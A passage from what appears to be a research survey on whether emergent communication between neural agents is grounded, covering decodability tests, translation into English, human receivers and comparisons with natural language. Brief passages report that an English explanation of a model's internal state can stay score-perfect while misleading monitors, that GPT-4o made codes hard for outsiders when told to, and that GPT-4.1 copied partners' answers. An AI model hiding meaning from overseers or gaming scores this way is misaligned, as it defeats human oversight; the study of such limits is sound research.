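*Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) adapts the measure by having new receivers learn from a frozen sender while noise disturbs the channel. The paper also notes that the original measure lacked description and reproducibility, so scores from different studies may not measure quite the same thing.

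*Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) reports that languages from reconstruction games carried over to other games as well as or better than languages from referential games. This fits the earlier finding that reconstructing a target pushes agents to use the same message for similar things.

How quickly newcomers learn a language is weaker evidence of whether its symbols stand for concepts. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* found that new learners picked up a language more easily if its messages consisted of meaningful parts, even when they had a different architecture from the original agents. But Kharitonov (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, showed in two experiments that this depends on the task. For some tasks, learners acquired languages without such parts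 at least as quickly.

### Lookup tables and unseen items

A newcomer can also decode an arbitrary code if it has already seen every item. Suppose a sender gives each of the 16 coloured shapes its own name, as in code D. A newcomer that has seen all 16 with their names can reconstruct any of them perfectly by looking up its name, so its success would show only that the sender used names consistently.

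The difference appears with objects the newcomer has not seen. Suppose it has met eight of the 16 objects, chosen so that each colour appears with two shapes and each shape with two colours. If the sender uses one symbol for colour and another for shape, the newcomer can work out what every symbol means from these eight objects and decode messages about all 16. With code D, it can decode only messages about the eight it has met. *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020) gives the general rule. For a language without internal structure, the number of meanings a learner can express is the number of possible meanings times the probability of having observed any one of them. For a structured language, it depends on how many feature values, such as individual colours and shapes, the learner has observed.

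Passing this test rules out memorisation, but the code may still follow properties that no person would think of naming. Code B, the Latin square, looks haphazard but follows a rule. If one numbers the colours and the shapes each in binary (00, 01, 10, 11), in the order of the table, the symbol depends only on which binary digits of the two numbers differ. A newcomer that discovered this rule could predict the symbol for an unseen object, even though the code groups a red circle with a yellow star.

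The generator in EmCom-Diffusion had not seen the 5,000 test photographs, so it can't have reproduced them from memory. Learning one representation per symbol also leaves little room for memorising more than 100,000 photographs. But the test photographs show the same kinds of scene as the training photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues examined a brain-imaging dataset whose pictures come from MS-COCO and found that the pictures formed only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The training and test images overlapped heavily, and a test image often had close counterparts in the training set with a similar layout. Success on such images shows that the messages identify a familiar kind of scene, perhaps with some detail. A stricter test would fine-tune the generator without one kind of scene and then give it messages about that kind.

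However, failure on the stricter test would be hard to interpret. An English learner who had never encountered the word "giraffe" couldn't decode it, even though the word is grounded, but could understand "a tall animal with a long neck". Withholding a category therefore tests whether the language can describe a new kind of thing in familiar terms, which is more than grounding requires.

Changing the kind of picture can also reveal differences between codes that otherwise look the same. Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of agents on ImageNet, then tested the same pairs on the celebrity photographs without further training. Average success fell from 96.0 to 36.7 per cent, where guessing would give 0.1 per cent. Two pairs whose ImageNet scores differed by only 0.23 points scored 27.9 and 68.5 per cent on the faces. The higher-scoring pair's code relied much more on properties that also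 vary among faces.

### Training agents to be decodable

If a decodable message is evidence of grounding, one could train agents to produce decodable messages. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, without asking the receiver to do the decoding. Each agent has an autoencoder made of two networks. The first turns the agent's own view of the world into a string of discrete symbols, which the agent broadcasts to its partners. The second tries to rebuild the agent's internal features of that view from the symbols. Rewards from the game teach the agent how to act on the messages it receives, but do not directly teach it what to send.

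Lin and colleagues tried this in three games. In one, two agents each saw a photograph from one of ten classes and had to tell the other its class. In another, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents searched a grid for a goal. The table gives the average reward for the first two games, where the maximum is 1, and the average number of steps the search took in the third.

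| How agents learned to send messages | Photographs | Doors | Search (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Rewards from the game | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Rewards plus incentives to signal and listen | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Rebuilding their own view | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

Agents that learned to send messages from rewards alone did about as badly as agents that couldn't communicate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the symbols having no shared reference at the start, when every message is noise to its receivers. Training the sender to reconstruct what it sees from what it sends gives the messages a stable connection to the surroundings before any agent has learned to use them. Also training the senders on rewards made performance worse in two of the games and left it about the same in the search.

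About 4,000 messages from the door game were grouped by similarity and compared with the scenes that went with each group. Messages in one group occurred when the red door was open, and those in another when neither agent could see a door. The agents also acted less randomly after the red door opened, which suggests that they used the message.

These symbols are grounded by design, in the sense that training ties them to what the agent observes. But they encode features the agent learns during the game, so a message can allow accurate reconstruction of those features and still leave out things a person would notice in the scene. The agents also send information about whatever they see, whether or not their partner needs it, and Lin and colleagues expect the method to fail where agents must be selective. Different agents can use different symbols for the same thing, so a receiver may have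 to learn a separate code for each partner.

A reconstruction score cannot show that an outsider would understand the code without training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves this for systems in which one network describes a language model's internal state in English and another rebuilds the state from the description. If the first network consistently swapped words and the second swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the description would be misled. The same holds for emergent symbols, although they have no ordinary meanings for a swap to contradict. If the sender in EmCom-Diffusion swapped symbols 37 and 112 in every message, a generator fine-tuned on the altered messages could reach the same score, and a person would still need a dictionary to read either version.

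## Translation into natural language and tests on people

A dictionary for an emergent language would pair each message with an English phrase that means the same. Researchers have tried to find these pairs using three definitions of "means the same": the two expressions lead a listener to the same belief, go with the same picture, or play the same role in the overall pattern of their languages.

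### Messages that lead to the same belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, worked with agents that exchanged lists of 64 numbers instead of symbols. They had no paired examples, because nobody speaks both this code and English. Recording what people and agents send in the same situation would not have solved the problem. In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other must cross a junction, and one driver might report a position where another announces a move. Andreas and colleagues therefore compared messages by what a listener should believe after receiving them:

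1. Record agents playing with agents and people playing with people. For each group, fit a model of how likely a speaker is to send each message in each situation.
2. Take one of the agents' messages, z. Use Bayes' rule to calculate what a listener should believe about the speaker's situation, β = p(x_a | z, x_b), where x_a is what the speaker sees and x_b is what the listener sees.
3. Do the same for each English phrase that people used in the game.
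4. Measure the gap between the two beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/p′), where p is the probability of a situation after the agent's message and p′ its probability after the phrase. Identical beliefs give 0.
5. Average the gap over the situations in which speakers would use both, and choose the phrase with the smallest average.

Suppose the available English words are colour words, shape words and "thing". Symbol 1 of code A and the word "red" lead to the same belief in every round, so the gap is 0. Symbol 1 of code B covers four objects that share no colour or shape. "Red" rules out three of the four, so its gap is infinite. "Thing" is the best available word, with an average gap of 0.8 bits. The method would therefore produce a translation even for code B, and only the size of the gap would show that the translation is poor.

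Andreas and colleagues considered choosing translations that match the listener's actions instead of its beliefs. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and the other has words only for "few" and "many" sides. The listener must pull a lever marked large or small, according to the size of the shape. The belief-based translation of "hexagon" is "many", but in this game only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever. A translation chosen only for its result would therefore mislead the listener about the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. Their method thus treats every message as a description, even if the agents use it as a command.

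They also proved that a rational listener who relies on a translation chosen this way loses at most √(2D) in expected reward, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average gap is at most D. D is in natural units, where 1 bit is about 0.69. A gap of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2. Code B's gap of 0.8 bits, or 0.55 natural units, gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1. A listener who heard "thing" would have to guess and would win half the games, while one who knew the code would win 90 per cent.

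The agents played the driving game and two reference games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds. Andreas and colleagues tested a translation by giving a listener the translated message and asking which of two situations the speaker had been in. The English-speaking listener was usually a statistical model fitted to human data. Its choices matched those of real people 83 per cent of the time on colours and 77 per cent on the other two tasks.

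Belief matching beat the alternatives in both reference games. With colours, the model listener did slightly better with translated agent messages than with human ones, which suggests that the agents' colour terms were at least as informative as people's. The driving game was much harder. The model listener picked the right situation 57 per cent of the time from translated agent messages, compared with 77 per cent from human messages and 50 per cent from randomly chosen phrases. Agents reading each other's messages were right 85 per cent of the time, so the translation lost information that the messages carried, perhaps because no phrase in the human games expressed it.

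### Messages that go with the same picture

If the agents describe photographs that already have captions, each message can be paired with the caption of its photograph. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary translation network on 50,000 such pairs. They wanted a score for emergent languages more than a working translator, so they trained the network only briefly, assuming that a language closer to English would be quicker to learn. The score, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the translation and the caption.

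A message and a caption can describe the same picture without meaning the same thing. The message might convey that a photograph is dark, while the caption says that a cat is sitting on a sofa. The translator would then learn which kinds of caption tend to go with dark photographs.

The translator can also succeed when no symbol stands for a concept. Like any learner that picks up a code from examples, it may memorise whole messages, and only a test on unseen combinations of features would reveal this.

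Yao and colleagues judged their score by whether it predicted how useful an emergent language is for learning human languages. They measured this usefulness with a method called corpus transfer.

### Emergent text as training material

In corpus transfer, a language model trains first on a large collection of emergent messages and then on a small amount of text in a human language. Yao and colleagues measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among at each step. Pretraining on 2 million emergent symbols lowered perplexity by an average of 24.6 per cent across ten languages, compared with training on the human text alone.

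Across 200 snapshots of languages taken during training, the translation score had a correlation with this benefit of 0.76 for Romanian and 0.83 for Hebrew. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.74 for success in the original game, and 0.03 and 0.003 for topographic similarity.

However, this benefit is weak evidence that the emergent language refers to anything, because a meaningless language of balanced brackets also lowered perplexity. Yao and colleagues ran further controls with 15 million symbols of pretraining. The table gives the resulting perplexities (lower is better).

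| Text used for pretraining | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages about photographs | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages with their symbols shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages about random numbers | 245 | 489 |
| Messages from an untrained sender | 313 | 575 |

Shuffling the symbols within each message removed little of the benefit, so most of it did not depend on their order. The row for random numbers is an average of three runs, and in two of them the agents failed to learn the game. In the third they won more than 90 per cent of games, and their messages gave a Hebrew perplexity of 388. Although these messages described only noise, they achieved about four fifths of the improvement that messages about photographs did.

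In *XferBench*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) turned corpus transfer into a benchmark that needs only a file of messages. They acknowledge that the meanings of the messages would provide richer evidence, but including them would restrict the benchmark to certain kinds of games. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, the same researchers tuned a referential game to do well on this benchmark. The best languages did better than all the earlier emergent ones and even the Hindi text, but much worse than Mandarin, French and Arabic. The agents' inputs were lists of abstract attributes, not pictures, so a language can resemble human text statistically to this degree without referring to anything in the human world.

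Yao and colleagues' second transfer task does depend on pictures. They trained a captioning network to produce emergent messages from photographs, then retrained it on English captions. With 50,000 captioned photographs, this raised CIDEr, a score for overlap with human captions, from 78.3 to 82.8. Pretraining on English captions raised it to 88.8. In a smaller test, pretraining on emergent messages scored 62.5, compared with 60.9 for no pretraining and about 59 for both shuffled messages and random brackets. This is better evidence that the messages carry information about the photographs, although the gain of 1.6 points over no pretraining is small.

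### Translation without paired examples

Translation is possible without paired examples if the two languages describe similar things in similar proportions. Suppose 40 per cent of the objects in a game are red, 30 per cent blue, 20 per cent green and 10 per cent yellow. Someone with only a pile of code A messages and a separate pile of English colour words could match the most common symbol with "red", the next with "blue", and so on. If all four colours were equally common, the frequencies would fit all 24 possible dictionaries equally well. Longer messages give more clues because certain words tend to occur together, such as "racket" and "court".

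*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, by Levy, Paradise and colleagues, applies this idea to agents' six-symbol messages about photographs from MS-COCO. For the translator, Levy and colleagues took a neural network that had already learned English and trained it further on the messages and on English captions, without telling it which message went with which caption. The network learned to restore sentences from which words had been removed or moved (denoising), and to recover a sentence after translating it into the other language and back (back-translation).

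Levy and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), according to which success may depend on how complex the two languages are and how much they have in common. Levy and colleagues also warn that the method can fail when the languages or their subject matter differ greatly. They avoided a mismatch in subject matter by taking the English captions from the same collection of photographs. The captions were not paired with the messages, but they covered the same subjects, such as tennis courts and giraffes, in the same proportions. A translator would lack this help with a language whose subject matter was unknown.

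Levy and colleagues compared four versions of the game, which differed in how closely the nine distractors resembled the target. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a human caption, here the best match among five. The CLIP score uses a neural network to measure how well a text fits a photograph.

| Game | Distractors for a giraffe | Success among 10 | BLEU | CLIP score |
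|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any photographs | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | One photograph from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | Photographs of animals | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category | Other photographs of giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Human captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations closed a little under a third of the gap between the scores for untrained agents and human captions.

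The inter-category language translated best. Its lead in BLEU is about four times the standard error, but the CLIP scores are too close to distinguish the four games. Harder games did not produce more translatable languages, contrary to what Levy and colleagues had expected. They suggest that distractors from other categories encourage the sender to convey the target's category, which captions usually mention. But the random game also draws many distractors from other categories, and its language scored only 6.85.

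To find out what scores to expect, Levy and colleagues translated Chinese captions into English with the same system and reached a BLEU of 5.65. This result does not show that the emergent languages are closer to English than Chinese is, because the system had only about 30,000 Chinese captions to learn from, and those captions contain more information than the agents' messages.

### Where the English comes from

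The system translated a Chinese caption about two zebras strolling across a grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The translation is fluent and fits the setting but names the wrong animal. Back-translation can't correct this mistake if the system translates "elephants" back to the Chinese word for "zebras", just as a reconstruction score can't detect a consistent swap of words. People who read Chinese can spot the error, but nobody can read an emergent language, so a similar error there can only be found by checking the translation against the photograph.

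The translator also adds details that the message can't have contained. Messages in the inter-category game had an average entropy of 7.7 bits, equivalent to about 210 equally likely messages for all the photographs. Captions in this collection average more than ten words and can distinguish far more scenes, so much of a full caption must come from what the translator has learned about English captions in general. In the category game, the translator turned a message that only repeated symbol 53 into "A man riding a skateboard down a street."

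Levy and colleagues noticed this tendency themselves. One translation mentioned a laptop "and a mouse", but the photograph showed no mouse. They suspect the system was padding its sentences to the usual length of a caption. Other translations described a woman on a tennis court as a man and a black shirt as blue. These examples come from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical translations are presumably worse.

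The untrained agents are a weak control for this problem. None of the word sequences in their translations occurred in the training text, so the translator was evidently producing gibberish. The comparison doesn't show how a translator would score if it ignored the message and wrote a plausible caption. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different photograph would show that. Omoto and Taniguchi's earlier comparison is somewhat reassuring, because translations did help to pick out the right photograph when the candidates' captions differed.

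A stricter test would ask readers to choose between a true caption and a false one that differs in a single detail. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes such a test for a related kind of translator, which turns a language model's internal state into English. A second language model read the English text and had to pick the true account of a conversation from several fluent ones, the rest of which had one or two claims changed. On a scale where 0 is the score without relevant evidence and 100 per cent is perfect, it reached 12 per cent for one of the models under study and about 25 per cent for the other. When it read the conversation itself, it reached at least 92 per cent. Yet for the first model, the English texts were good enough to identify which conversation they described, with scores of 58 to 74 per cent. Translations of emergent messages may have the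 same weakness, since they usually get the overall theme of a scene right but often get the details wrong.

### What good and bad translations show

A translation that beats a proper control is evidence that the messages are tied to something English can describe. For example, a translator can't learn to mention tennis for the right photographs unless the messages for tennis photographs differ from the rest. But the translation will describe the scene in human terms regardless of what the sender responds to, so a symbol for green backgrounds may be translated as "giraffe" if the green photographs mostly show giraffes.

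The belief-based method is better protected against this kind of error if the game includes green scenes without giraffes, because "giraffe" would then lead to the wrong belief in those rounds. It also accounts for what the listener can see, which matters for relational codes. If a symbol means "the brighter one", the same target gets different symbols beside different distractors, so a translator that pairs messages with captions won't find a fixed description of the target that fits the symbol. The belief-based method could find "the brighter one" if people in the game had used that phrase, but it would still find nothing suitable for code C, whose ranking matches no human comparison.

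A low translation score is harder to interpret than a high one. The agents in the supercategory game won more often than those in the category game, but their language scored lower in translation. They used more of their symbols and more varied messages, which Levy and colleagues suggest made translation harder. A low score may also mean that the sender described things the captions leave out, such as lighting or camera angle. The photographs that translated well also differed between languages from the same game with different random starting points. A low score for one translator and one set of captions is therefore weak evidence that a language lacks grounding.

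### People as receivers

A more direct test is to put a person in the receiver's place. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in their 2016 study, but first they had to give the symbols English names. They changed the sender's training so that it spent half its time playing the game and half learning to label photographs with 100 object names. Both tasks used the same layer of its network, and the vocabulary had 100 symbols, one for each name.

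The agents still learned to win essentially every game. The sender used 88 symbols, and purity was 70 per cent, 37 points above chance, compared with 41 per cent, 23 points above chance, for the same kind of sender without the labelling task. In 632 test games the target belonged to one of the 100 labelled classes, and the sender chose the symbol for the correct name in 47 per cent of these, where guessing would give 1 per cent. In the other 53 per cent it used a symbol with the wrong name, and the receiver nearly always found the target anyway. The labelling task had made the code more like English, but the agents did not depend on the English meanings to win.

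For the test on people, Lazaridou and colleagues repeated the training with the same labelling task but took the game's pictures from another collection, ReferItGame, which pairs regions of photographs with people's descriptions of them. They chose 298 pairs of regions, up to three for each symbol, and replaced each symbol with its English name. For each pair, ten people picked the region that seemed more related to the word, and they chose the target 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

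Only 25 of the 298 pairs had a description that contained one of the 100 names, so in most cases no available word was an obvious fit. For a stretch of sea the sender produced "dolphin", and all ten people chose the right picture. For a patch of land it produced "fence", and eight out of ten did. Lazaridou and colleagues compare this to metonymy, referring to a thing by the name of something associated with it. But the sender may have made no such association, because photographs of dolphins are full of blue water and a network that learned "dolphin" from them may respond to the water itself. People could choose the right picture because they know that dolphins live in the sea.

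The result is encouraging but limited. The researchers used only games that the trained receiver had won, which probably made the task easier for people. People also chose between only two pictures each time. Because the names came from the labelling task, the test shows that a sender can apply human labels to new pictures. A code that develops without labels has no words for people to judge.

Recent tests on people mostly use agents that already know English. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, described one of ten artificial flags. Fifteen people then tried to pick the flag from the description alone. The table shows the percentage of correct choices; guessing would give 10%.

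| Receiver | Ordinary English, up to five words | Invented concise language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 71 |
| Average of four models | 80 | 47 |

No receiver saw the invented dictionary. GPT-4o did much better than people with the concise language, probably in part because it was decoding words written by a copy of itself. People did even worse when the sender was told to make its code hard for outsiders to read.

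The drop from 85 to 43 per cent doesn't measure the effect of invented words alone, because the descriptions also shrank from five words to one. GPT-4o often built its new words from English ones. In one game it defined "Twinstar" as two green stars on a striped background, and a person could guess much of that from the word. The 43 per cent is therefore not evidence that people can read a language developed from scratch.

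People can fail to find the target even when it is described in plain English. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024), two parties saw the same scene from different positions, and the speaker had to take the listener's viewpoint into account. Pairs of people succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, three people judged each one, and a majority chose the right object in only 64.9 per cent of scenes. The words had their ordinary English meanings, so the failures came from how the model used them to single out an object. Likewise, when people fail to understand an emergent language, its symbols may still be grounded, and the sender may be choosing them badly for a human listener.

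People also had far less preparation in these tests than the new neural networks that Chaabouni and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on a finished language. A fairer comparison would show people a few hundred messages with their pictures, then test them on new messages. If people learned the emergent code faster than an arbitrary code with the same number of symbols, such as code B, that would be good evidence that the emergent code's categories resemble human ones.

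## Why comparison with natural language is hard

An emergent language could do badly in such an experiment and still be grounded. Its symbols might track real features of the agents' surroundings that no human language has a word for, which might make it as hard for people to learn as an arbitrary code. According to Peters and colleagues, useful metrics for such a language are hard to devise because they need a standard that people already understand, and those standards usually come from natural language. Researchers therefore end up comparing emergent languages with human ones, even where the two have little in common.

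### Concepts without a label

Code B, the Latin square, did no better than chance against colour and shape labels, although each of its symbols stands for one pattern of differences between the binary numbers of an object's colour and shape. If a researcher adds these patterns to the list of labels, code B gets a perfect score for adjusted mutual information, context independence and Concept-Best-Matching. Code A, the colour vocabulary, drops to code B's earlier scores when it is scored against the same patterns. The agents are the same throughout, so the changes in score come from the researcher's choice of labels.

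A researcher could justify any code in this way, by labelling each object with the symbol the agents used for it, so there has to be some independent reason for adding a label. Code B's rule provides a reason because it is short and predicts the symbol for an object the researcher has not yet checked. Most of the 2.6 million ways of splitting the 16 objects have no such rule, and describing them takes a list of all the objects. Testing a newcomer on unseen objects can therefore distinguish a systematic code from a list, even if people have no word for what the symbols track. But this test doesn't show how the agents' concepts relate to human ones, so it doesn't compare the code with natural language.

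Human languages can also score lower when they are measured against another language's labels. Many languages have a single word for green and blue. If a researcher scored such a vocabulary on the 16 objects against the four English colour words, it would get 75 per cent for purity and 0.75 for both context independence and Concept-Best-Matching. The word for green and blue is as firmly tied to the objects as the English words are, and the score is lower only because the two languages divide colours differently. A researcher who saw the same score for an emergent language would probably conclude that the agents had only partly learned colours.

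### Letters, words and endings

Many scores test for one symbol per concept. English would fail such a test if we treated its letters as the symbols, because a letter such as the "d" in "dog" has no meaning on its own. Peters and colleagues note that researchers often use "word" and "symbol" interchangeably, but their own notation separates words, which carry meaning, from the characters that make them up, which don't. A list of numbered symbols from an emergent language doesn't show whether the symbols are words or characters.

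Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, designed a game in which the symbols had to work like letters. The sender received a list of attributes, and the receiver had to reconstruct it from a nine-character message written in an alphabet of eight characters. In one version, the first attribute had 42 values and stood for the root of a verb, such as "sing". The other two stood for tense, with two values, and person, with three. Eight characters can't name 42 roots one by one, so the agents had to build meaningful units out of meaningless characters, as human languages do with sounds.

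Gilberti and colleagues used two automatic methods to find those units. One detects places where the next character suddenly becomes harder to predict, which often happens at the start of a new unit. The other, byte-pair encoding, is a compression method that keeps merging characters that often occur side by side. They then measured whether the units identified single attributes better than individual characters did. On average, the units from byte-pair encoding did in every version of the game.

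They also ran the methods on human language, using 50 samples each of Spanish and Arabic verb forms in the same format of root, tense and person. Up to 76 per cent of the Spanish samples split into units that passed the check, but at most 8 per cent of the Arabic ones did. Spanish mostly adds endings to a root, whereas Arabic changes the vowels inside it, much as English turns "sing" into "sang", so the Arabic root is not an unbroken string. Since nearly all the Arabic samples failed the test, failing it doesn't show that an emergent language lacks meaningful parts.

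Topographic similarity scores also need calibrating, because even a perfectly regular language can score well below 1, the maximum. Gilberti and colleagues built artificial languages in which every attribute value had its own fixed string of characters, and these scored only about 0.63. An artificial language with strings for combinations of values scored 0.24. The emergent languages averaged 0.25 in the version with 42 roots, two tenses and three persons, and only one, at 0.51, reached the range of the Spanish and Arabic samples. The emergent languages were therefore less regular than real verb forms by this measure, but their scores look less low when compared with 0.63 instead of 1.

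Part of the gap may come from fusion, in which one unit expresses several attributes at once. The Spanish ending "-amos", for example, conveys first person, plural and present tense. A dictionary that pairs each symbol with one concept cannot represent such an ending. To detect fusion, Gilberti and colleagues treated each pair of attributes as one attribute and checked which pair gave the highest topographic similarity. In six of eight emergent languages, the best pair was tense and person. Human languages also often fuse these two, but much more rarely fuse a root with its tense, as English does in "went". If all three possible pairs were equally likely, tense and person would be the best pair in six or more of eight languages only about 2 per cent of the time. Fusing tense and person may be more common because it adds few units. Two tenses and three persons need five separate units or six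 fused ones, whereas 42 roots and two tenses need 44 separate units or 84 fused ones.

This comparison is fairer than most because the human and emergent languages express meanings from the same kind of grid. Gilberti and colleagues caution that two languages are not a representative sample. The grid also leaves out most of what the verbs mean. Root 17 is a number, equally different from all the other roots, while "walk" is closer in meaning to "run" than to "freeze". The study compares how languages build forms, so it can't show that an emergent language refers to the things Spanish verbs refer to.

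### Looking like a language

Another approach compares the statistics of the messages with those of human text. Havrylov and Titov used the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this:

D(k) = Σ P(m|k) log₂ [P(m|k) / P_NL(m)]

Here P(m|k) is the probability that the sender produces message m for target k, and P_NL(m) is the probability of m in natural language. Nobody knows P_NL(m) exactly, so a language model trained on human text estimates it. A lower divergence means a closer resemblance to natural language. Havrylov and Titov used the divergence as a training signal, and Peters and colleagues list it as a metric for grounding.

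The language model scores the message without access to the target. If a sender described every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, in good English, its average divergence would not change, provided cats and dogs were equally common. Havrylov and Titov therefore called the resulting grounding weak.

As a metric, the formula also penalizes informative messages. Averaged over all targets, the divergence equals the mutual information between messages and targets plus the divergence between the sender's overall output and natural language, so it can reach 0 only if the messages reveal nothing about the target. A sender that gave each of 1,024 equally likely targets its own ordinary English sentence would score at least 10 bits, while one that produced English sentences at random could score 0. The divergence makes more sense as a training signal, because the reward for winning the game pushes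 the sender to keep its messages informative.

XferBench, Boldt and Mortensen's corpus-transfer benchmark, measures how closely an emergent language resembles human language by training a language model on emergent messages and then testing how well it learns human text. Between the two stages, the procedure erases the model's tables for converting symbols to and from its internal representations, so the model loses what it learned about particular symbols and keeps only what it learned about processing sequences in general. The score is an average over ten human languages, from Basque to Urdu.

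The benchmark needs only a file of messages, so what the messages mean can't affect the score. If every message were reassigned to the wrong picture, the file would contain the same messages and get the same score. Boldt and Mortensen describe their measure as one meaningful notion of quality among others. They ask how useful a language is for machine learning and how similar it is to human language as neural networks process it, not what its messages refer to.

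In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, the same researchers ran 1,171 trials in their four main searches for game settings whose languages score well on this benchmark. Their best languages used about 1,000 different symbols, while only one of the eight earlier systems in their comparison had used more than 70. Languages with higher symbol entropy tended to score better, and a search for high entropy alone found languages about as good as the best earlier emergent one. Success in the game also correlated with the score, but less strongly (0.40 in magnitude, compared with 0.57 for entropy).

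The best emergent languages scored higher than Hindi, but this may reflect the Hindi text sample more than Hindi itself. The sample had an entropy of about 7 bits per token, compared with about 11 for human languages generally, and it scored as poorly as that entropy would predict. Even the best emergent languages lacked the word frequencies typical of human languages, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

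Such measures are useful because some resemblance in form is necessary before other comparisons make sense. Researchers can't look for nouns and verbs in a language with 20 symbols, because parts of speech are large classes of words that behave alike. Boldt and Mortensen recommend vocabularies of around 10,000 symbols partly for this reason. A good score makes a language a better candidate for comparison, but researchers still have to examine separately what its symbols refer to.

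### What people do with words

The comparison also assumes that human words have settled meanings. Quine's "gavagai" example raises a philosophical doubt about this. A more practical doubt comes from research on conversation, which finds that people often agree on what an expression refers to while they are talking, by building common ground.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested this with pictures of baskets, which were hard to name. One partner, the director, had 12 baskets in a set order and described them by text message. The other, the matcher, had to pick them out of 16 and put them in the same order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets in new orders, and the partners could freely ask questions and correct each other.

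One pair of people tried several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds, then settled on "scary rodent". Psychologists call such an agreement a conceptual pact. It holds for a while between particular partners, whereas a convention is known to a whole language community. Scoring the expression against a dictionary would show that it names the wrong category, but for these two people it picked out exactly one basket. In this respect a pact is much like an emergent code, which two agents also settle on because it works for them.

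Some of the partners were copies of GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The table shows the average change in accuracy and number of words from one round to the next.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy (points per round) | Words (per round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 | −75 |
| Model | Model | 18 | −5.3 | +11 (not significant) |
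| Model | Person | 17 | −15.3 | −25 (not significant) |
| Person | Model | 22 | −1.1 (not significant) | −129 (not significant) |

Accuracy rose from 80 per cent to above 90 for pairs of people, but fell from 92 per cent to 77 for pairs of models. People used fewer words each round. Models used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. The models' descriptions overlapped heavily with those of the previous round because they repeated long descriptions, not because they agreed on short ones.

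Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model showed no ability to build common ground. The evidence from its accuracy is less clear. Model directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which is a mistake about the task rather than about meaning. With reasoning switched on, pairs of models scored 92 to 100 per cent in the last round at all three levels of effort. Each level had only one or two dialogues, and one misplaced basket lowers the score by 8 points, so there is no clear trend. The models remained wordy, however, which is better evidence that they did not adapt to what their partners already knew.

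*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern with older models in a game where two partners work out which photographs they share. Pairs of people scored 16.6 out of 18 with 338 words in 74 short turns, while pairs of GPT-4.1 models scored 15.0 with 800 words in 15 turns. Some of the models' success did not depend on understanding, because GPT-4.1 often copied its partner's answers, which raised its score when the correct answers happened to match.

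Imai and colleagues also used a neural network to measure how well each description fitted its photograph. The fit declined over the rounds for people, though they still did very well at the task. As partners came to know what they were referring to, they left out visual detail. Their language would therefore score as less grounded on a metric that measures how closely messages match pictures, even as their mutual understanding improved.

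An emergent language therefore has at least two human counterparts, the dictionary and the pact, and it may resemble one without resembling the other. Comparing how communication changes over repeated rounds avoids having to choose between them. Researchers can measure message length, reuse of earlier symbols and accuracy on numbered symbols without translating them. The agents would need to remember earlier rounds, though, because a sender without memory that always chooses its most probable symbols will send the same message for the same target every time. Its messages for that target would overlap completely from round to round but never get shorter.

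### Teaching agents a human language

Training agents on human language removes many of these difficulties. In their survey, Peters and colleagues call this a language prior and distinguish two ways of imposing it. In injection, agents learn from examples of human language. In divergence estimation, training pushes the statistics of their messages towards those of human language, as Havrylov and Titov did. Peters and colleagues separate such work from experiments in which a language evolves without a prior, because agents that learn an existing language are not inventing one.

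Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches in five small worlds. In one, four agents had to catch two prey on a grid, and each agent could see only the 25 squares around it. The researchers wrote a program that used a simple language to describe what an agent saw, for example by giving the direction of a prey as "North" or "South East". While learning to hunt, the agents learned to produce these descriptions and to match them with observations.

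Toquebiau and colleagues compared these agents with three kinds that developed their own signals. One kind learned only from the reward. Another also had to rebuild its observations from its messages. The third learned to bring its messages close to a neural network's representation of the same descriptions. The language-trained agents did best in all five worlds, though they struggled early on in one of them. They sent an average of 1.19 symbols per message, while the others sent two or four continuous numbers.

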